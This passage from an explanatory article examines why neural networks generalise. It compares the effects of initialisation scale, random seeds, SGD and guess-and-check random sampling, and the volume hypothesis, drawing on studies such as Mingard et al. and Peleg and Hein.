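The weight-decay measure behaves similarly. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay of 0.001 gives a measure of 0.94 and a gap of 17.4 points. Increasing the weight decay to 0.005 raises the measure to 4.7 and reduces the gap to 0.9 points. The SGD measure also reached 4.7 in one schedule, but with a gap of 9.7 points, so values of different measures are not interchangeable.

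The measures also leave out the size of the gradient. Once a network fits every training image confidently, $g$ is close to zero for every batch and the imbalance stops shrinking, but the sums keep growing. This might be one reason 5,000 epochs helped so little. Das and colleagues present the measures as a way of organising their results, not as a theorem about real ResNets.

### The scale and the random draw are different things

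At a fixed scale, changing the seed made little difference to accuracy. With SGD and batches of 128, the standard deviation across ten seeds was 0.3 points at the smallest scale and 0.7 at the largest, compared with 26.5 points between scales. Each seed also changed the data order, so the initial weights alone cannot have had a much larger effect.

The scale of the initial weights can matter even when the random draw hardly does. Experiments that vary only the seed, including most comparisons of trained networks, do not test the effect of scale.

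Even if training removes the effect of the initialisation scale, the function a network learns may still depend on which random initial weights were drawn. Das and colleagues compared only accuracy, and equally accurate networks can still label many images differently.

The random draw of initial weights can matter more when training is fragile. A 56-layer ResNet trained with SGD at the smallest initialisation scale averaged 71.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. At the largest scale, it fitted only 61% of the training images, so the problem there was fitting the training data.

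### The functions that random weights favour

Some researchers doubt that SGD is the main reason networks generalise. An untrained network is biased towards some functions because many more weight settings produce them than produce others. The function prior $P(f)$ is the share of random weight settings that produce function $f$. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* whether SGD's bias towards some functions simply comes from this prior.

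They compared two probabilities. One is the chance that random weights give $f$, counting only the settings that fit the training set $S$:

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the share of all random settings that fit $S$. The other, $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, is the chance that a training run ends at $f$.

In an invented example, one random network in ten fits the training data, and the networks that fit can label two unseen images in four ways.

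| Labels for the two new images | Share of all random networks | Share of random networks that fit | Share of SGD runs, if SGD adds no preference | Share of SGD runs, if it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both correct | 8% | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Only the first correct | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 2% |
| Only the second correct | 0.4% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Both wrong | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Mingard and colleagues estimated the SGD probabilities by training 10,000 to a million networks per experiment. They used two-class tasks such as sorting film reviews, and identified each function by the labels it gave to a set of test examples. They estimated $P_B$, the probability for random networks, using Gaussian processes, which describe how infinitely wide networks behave. The two probabilities were closely correlated for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Among functions that fitted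 the training data, $P_B$ varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and was much higher for simple functions with few test errors. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason for generalisation, while the optimiser and batch size make smaller differences.

This comparison has two main weaknesses. The agreement might not hold in real networks, which have finite width. Most of the runs also stopped at the first epoch without training errors, so the comparison leaves out anything SGD adds later.

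The function prior cannot easily explain the 26-point gap between scales either, because scale barely affects it. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number rescales the logits but never changes the predicted class, so the prior over labels is the same at every scale. This holds only approximately for the networks in the scale experiment, which had bias terms and batch normalisation.

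### Guessing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) removed the optimiser. Their guess-and-check method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly.

This method takes too much computation for all but tiny training sets. Random labels for 16 images in two classes are all correct about once in 65,000 tries, and for 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained LeNets with just over 10,000 weights on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. These networks could easily overfit, since some settings of the weights classified every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Yet the random networks that fitted the training images did about as well on the test images as networks trained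 with SGD.

The volume hypothesis holds that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. If so, any method that fits the data would usually find a solution that generalises well. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) suggested a similar explanation in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They found settings near SGD's path that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Since such bad solutions exist nearby, something must make SGD miss them.

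However, the comparison with guess-and-check depended on grouping networks by loss. Chiang and colleagues first rescaled the weights, because enlarging the weights of a network that already fits the data can lower its loss. They then compared random and trained networks with similar losses. They acknowledged that SGD did much better without this grouping, because most random networks that fit the data have a higher loss.

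They also tried gradient-free searches that improve the weights step by step, which can handle more images. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the searches do not sample the space of solutions evenly, so they are not a direct test of the volume hypothesis.

### What SGD adds

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the original experiment had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 LeNets to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images, and collected 2,000 random networks that fitted the same images.

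| Initial weights | Average test accuracy, SGD | Average test accuracy, guess-and-check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| A standard smaller scale | 96.3% | Similar to above |

Large initial weights produce large logits, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies all the training images correctly, and SGD practically stops. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms, making every weight five times as large makes the logits $5^5 = 3{,}125$ times as large. If the correct class's logit led by 0.01, it now leads by about 31, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that lead falls from about 0.5 to less than $10^{-13}$. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem because it uses only the predicted classes.

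In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted every training image. Almost all of them improved on the test images and ended up about as good as normally trained networks. This is strong evidence that SGD contributes to generalisation in this setting, since the architecture, training images and starting fit were the same.

The results are consistent with both views. Guessing the class would give 50% accuracy, and random networks achieve about 71% of SGD's improvement over that. But networks trained with SGD make 78% fewer errors than random ones. The architecture may explain why these networks generalise at all, and SGD explains much of how well they do so.

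Comparing networks with equally low losses does not support the stronger claim that SGD is unnecessary, because properly initialised SGD reached such low losses that hardly any random networks were available for comparison. If the best solutions are rare among all those that fit the training data, and SGD nearly always finds them, then SGD must be biased towards them.

Peleg and Hein also changed the size of the networks, using LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets:

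- Wider networks generalised better with SGD, but random networks stayed about the same, as did the chance that a random network fitted the data. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.
- Deeper random networks generalised worse, and SGD either stayed level or got worse too. They attribute this effect to the architecture.

Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks improve with width. They compared networks within the same range of loss, after dividing each network's output by the sizes of its weight matrices. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by how sharply it responds to changes in the image, and found that random networks get worse with width. Average test accuracy, which needs no such correction, hardly changed with width.

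All these experiments used two classes and at most a few dozen images. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and deep networks are known to do well with plenty of data.

### Theory and larger training sets

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about random sampling, or guess-and-check, because they study different networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) examines matrix factorisation, in which a network multiplies a chain of weight matrices to recover an unknown matrix from limited measurements. It proves that guess-and-check gets worse as matrices become wider and better as the chain becomes longer. Peleg and Hein found no clear effect of width and a harmful effect of depth, so neither result seems to apply to all networks.

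In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved that uniformly random ReLU networks that fit the data can generalise if a much smaller network could explain the data. A large network can contain the small one in many ways. For example, if an extra hidden unit has outgoing weights near zero, its incoming weights can take almost any value. Solutions built around the small network can therefore fill much more of the parameter space than solutions that fit only the training examples.

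If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$, and the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, the error after $n$ examples is at most roughly

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For $w = 5$, $d = 2$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the top of the fraction is 100,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The guarantee still says nothing until there are well over 100,000 examples.

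The proof also allows for some wrong labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound includes a term of about $W\varepsilon$, so with a width of 1,000 the bound becomes useless once about one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem shows that good generalisation is possible without SGD, but does not establish that real networks generalise for this reason.

Newer experiments suggest that the answer depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares SGD with random sampling for three architectures on two datasets. SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, so the 13.5-point difference measured with 16 images is a poor guide to larger training sets. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) considers why more data helps. Under the volume hypothesis, training on a small set finds the solutions that take up the most weight space for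 that set. Adding data changes which weight settings still fit, and therefore which kind of solution takes up the most space.

The training recipe can still matter even if SGD's advantage over random sampling shrinks. With 40,000 images, SGD scored 26 points lower when the weights were badly scaled and the learning rate was low. That experiment did not include random sampling, which would be infeasible with so many images.

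### What similar functions from different starts imply

If runs with different initial weights compute similar functions, the similarity must come mainly from something the runs share rather than from the particular random draw. They may share the architecture, the data, the optimiser, the loss function and the scale of the initial weights, and the similarity alone does not show which of these matters.

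Consistent test accuracy across seeds does not show that the runs have learned something good. At the largest scale, SGD's test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points across seeds, but its average was 58.6%.

Changing one factor at a time helps separate the causes of generalisation. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels, different runs no longer learned images in the same order, which suggests that the shared order comes from the data. Replacing SGD with random sampling tests the optimiser's contribution. Mao and colleagues found that architecture separated training paths more than any other setting they compared, but networks that follow different paths can still reach the same test accuracy.

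Even then, the size of an effect depends on what stays fixed. These are average test accuracies for the 9-layer ResNet with batches of 128 images:

| Optimiser | Scale 0.1 | Scale 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 85.0% | 58.6% |
| Adam | 86.9% | 84.5% |

Switching from SGD to Adam adds 1.9 points at the small scale and 25.9 at the large one. Testing only one scale would therefore give a misleading estimate of how much the optimiser matters, and no fixed share of generalisation can be attributed to the optimiser or to initialisation. Measuring how they interact requires training networks with every combination of settings, as Das and colleagues did for scale, optimiser and batch size on a single dataset.
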